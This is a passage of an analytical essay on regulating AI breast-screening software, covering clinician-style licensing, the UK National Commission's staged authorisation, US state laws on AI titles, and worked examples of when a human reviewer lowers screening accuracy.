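Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act will require of such products from August 2028. That is debatable, because under Article 14 an overseer should be able to override the output in any particular case, and a radiologist who never sees a woman's mammogram has no reason to override her result.

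### Licensing software like a clinician

Some researchers want regulators to treat advanced AI more like a doctor than a device. Blumenthal and Patel (2024) made this case for generative AI in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*. For mammography software, a licence modelled on a doctor's could have four parts:

- an examination on mammograms that the company has never seen;
- a period of supervised practice, in which radiologists read every image and compare their results with the software's;
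- a limited scope, such as routine screening on certain machines;
- regular renewal, with a new examination and a review of missed cancers.

Software is in some ways easier to examine than a person. On a test with 20 cancers, a reader whose true sensitivity is 90% could score anywhere from about 75% to 100% by chance. Because software does not get tired, a regulator could test it on 1,000 cancers, which would narrow that range to about 88% to 92%.

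A good examination score may be weaker evidence of competence for software than for a radiologist. A radiologist who can spot a faint tumour will almost certainly notice that an image shows the wrong part of the body. Examiners cannot assume the same of software, which may have the harder skill without the easier one. They would have to think of such strange failures in advance and test for them directly.

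Updates also make it difficult to license software. Patients might wait months for an improvement if every new version had to repeat the examination and supervised practice, but without that requirement the company could replace the version that passed with one that nobody had tested.

The number of patients also matters. If a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year develops a habit that makes her miss one extra cancer per 10,000 readings, she will miss one more every two years. Vara's publications report that its software is used in 150,000 to 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. At the lower figure, the same decline in software that worked alone would mean 15 more missed cancers a month. A regulator can suspend one doctor without closing a screening programme, but suspending software that half a country uses could leave thousands of women waiting for results.

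Licensing also requires someone who can lose the licence and answer for mistakes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. A patient could not sue the software, so the duties of a licence would have to fall on the manufacturer or the hospital. The licence would then be much like device authorisation, which already limits a product's intended use and requires evidence before sale. Licensing would usefully add supervised practice and regular renewal, but a regulator could write both into device law without calling the software a practitioner.

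### What the UK National Commission recommended

The Commission's main proposal is for the regulator to authorise new AI models in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers put on their cars. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would gain fuller authorisation after performing safely with real patients.

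Only hospitals that could show they were ready for AI would take part in the early stages, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. That is sensible, but software that did well under the close supervision of a university hospital's specialists might do worse in a small hospital with few radiologists. Supervision also depends on people noticing the software's errors. If the supervising radiologists catch only 39% of the cancers the software misses, as the NHS readers did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, most of its worst errors will go unrecorded until interval cancers emerge.

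The commissioners had earlier compared AI systems directly with clinicians. Oversight should "mirror" the assessment of healthcare professionals, according to meeting minutes obtained by the magazine HSJ and described in Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. The minutes concern agentic AI, or systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Such a system would have to show its ability over time before taking on more complex work. The comparison suits most mammography software less well because that software performs one fixed task.

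The Commission also recommended:

- continuous monitoring of products in use, and a public way to look up safety problems with each one;
- fines for manufacturers that break the rules;
- contracts that divide responsibility for risks between the manufacturer and the hospital;
- a toolkit that hospitals can use to judge whether they are ready for a product;
- guidance for manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people use equipment.

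The last of these could help reviewers most directly. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) welcomes it on patient safety grounds. Under such guidance, manufacturers could be asked to test whether radiologists miss more cancers when they see a low AI score before reading the image.

The recommendations are less specific about professionals' competence. HTN describes a general call for "workforce capability" and clear responsibilities, so that front-line staff do not carry the full burden once a product is in use. MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells professionals to expect better information about AI tools and stronger training. The Royal College of Radiologists has promised a national lecture series for all doctors. None of these measures would test whether a particular reviewer notices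 wrong results.

Human oversight is mainly a condition that the public sets. In workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, the Health Foundation, a research charity, found that participants put accuracy first and also considered human oversight critical. The two conditions are usually compatible, but they conflict if a reviewer makes the result less accurate.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Acceptance does not by itself change the law. Ministers have committed to "exploring" staged authorisation, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on software updates by December 2026 and a consultation next year on how to classify AI devices.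 It is also starting a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing rules on real products, to study how devices are monitored after installation.

### US states that deny AI a licence or title

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. The American College of Radiology (ACR) summarises four laws, which differ in what they forbid.

| Law | What it forbids | Date |
|---|---|---|
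| Delaware House Bill 191 | AI agents may not hold licences as physicians, physician assistants, professional nurses or advanced practice nurses. AI tools may not use titles such as "doctor", "MD" or "RN". | Signed 23 April 2026 |
| Oregon House Bill 2748 | Nonhuman entities may not use certain nursing titles. | In force 1 January 2026 |
| Washington House Bill 2155 | Only a "human person" may practise as a registered nurse, licensed practical nurse or advanced registered nurse practitioner. Nonhuman entities may not use those titles. | In force 11 June 2026 |
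| California Assembly Bill 489 | AI developers and users may not imply that a tool holds a healthcare licence, or that a licensed person provided its work. | In force 1 January 2026 |

Oregon's and Washington's laws concern nursing, so they hardly affect imaging. Delaware's would block a proposal to give software a physician's licence. But as the College describes them, none of the four laws requires a person to review an image. A Delaware practice could presumably still use IDx-DR, which is an FDA-authorised device and needs no medical licence.

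California's law could affect how a hospital presents an autonomous result. If software judged an X-ray normal and the report went out under a radiologist's name, the patient might reasonably think the radiologist had read the X-ray. A report that clearly named the software as its source would avoid that problem, even though no one had looked at the image.

The federal rule that only qualified physicians may interpret mammograms is a much bigger obstacle to autonomous reading than a ban on the title "doctor". Even if the FDA authorised it, an American clinic probably could not use software in the way Vara's new certificate permits. A legislature that wants a person to check every scan would need a similar rule for other kinds of imaging, because a ban on the title does not require that check.

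### When the software does better without its reviewer

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and a programme has good evidence for these results:

| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 54 | 150 |
| Software with a reviewer | 51 | 200 |

This can happen even if the reviewer catches some of the software's errors, because she may also reject some of its correct flags. Here the software finds 90% of cancers. If the reviewer catches 40% of the cancers it misses, she adds about two. If she also rejects 10% of its correct flags, she loses about five. To avoid a net loss, she could reject no more than about 4.4% of the correct flags.

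The example is invented, but the pattern is common outside screening. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them not about medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gain when the person was better.

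Breast screening is less clear-cut than the invented case, where the reviewer makes both kinds of result worse, because a reviewer in breast screening often improves one and worsens the other. In the NHS arbitration study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration avoided about 33 false alarms for each cancer it missed, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that trade was worthwhile.

The argument for removing the reviewer is then that her check does more harm than good. In every 10,000 women, three have a cancer missed because of it and 50 healthy women have unnecessary tests. The programme also pays for her time, which she could spend on biopsies.

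A programme should first try changing how the reviewer works. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the software paired with a radiologist who could not see its results would have found more cancers than the software alone. The consensus meeting may reject some correct flags under that arrangement, but a poor result for one pairing of reviewer and software does not show that every pairing would do poorly.

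If no arrangement for human review helps, the usual objection to removing the reviewer is that someone must be accountable. This is a weak reason to keep a reviewer who makes care worse, because a company or hospital can be held responsible instead. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. A reviewer kept on only so that patients have someone to sue would be an example. Insurance from the manufacturer, as with IDx-DR, could compensate patients without the missed diagnoses that such a reviewer could cause.

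Rare failures are a better reason to keep the reviewer, because a trial may be too small to include them. If a fault made the software clear every woman at a site that screens 400 a week, it would miss about 2.4 cancers a week, and a reviewer who caught half of them would find 1.2 a week. But when the software is working normally, her review makes the site miss six more cancers a year, so the fault would have to last five weeks a year for her to offset that. Monitoring should show within days that the site has stopped recalling anyone.

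The reviewer is more valuable against a fault that monitoring cannot detect, such as missing the uncommon tumour type that accounts for 12 cancers a year. If she caught more than half of those cancers, she would save more women than are usually lost because of her review. She might not, because the software's reassuring scores could mislead her on these cancers too. The programme could measure this by testing reviewers on old cases of rare cancers.

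New scanners and different patients can also make the original comparison outdated. The software might do better without a reviewer in a trial of women over 50, but worse without one when the programme starts inviting women in their forties, who tend to have denser breasts. A limited authorisation would deal with changes that the programme knows about. The programme could bring reviewers back for the new group until there was enough evidence, provided it still employed enough reviewers.

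Public trust could decide the matter even if the software stayed accurate. Suppose 70% of women accept their invitation, and removing the reviewer raises the share of cancers found from 85% to 90%. If attendance then fell to 66%, the programme would find no more cancers than before:

> 0.70 × 85% ≈ 0.66 × 90%

A four-point fall would therefore cancel the benefit, assuming that the women who stayed away had the same risk as everyone else. The Commission's research suggests that many people would object to losing human oversight, but does not show how many would stop attending. Their views might also change if they knew that the reviewer made the result less accurate. A programme could test this by telling women plainly how each arrangement performs, offering autonomous reading at a few sites and comparing attendance there with attendance at sites that kept the reviewer.
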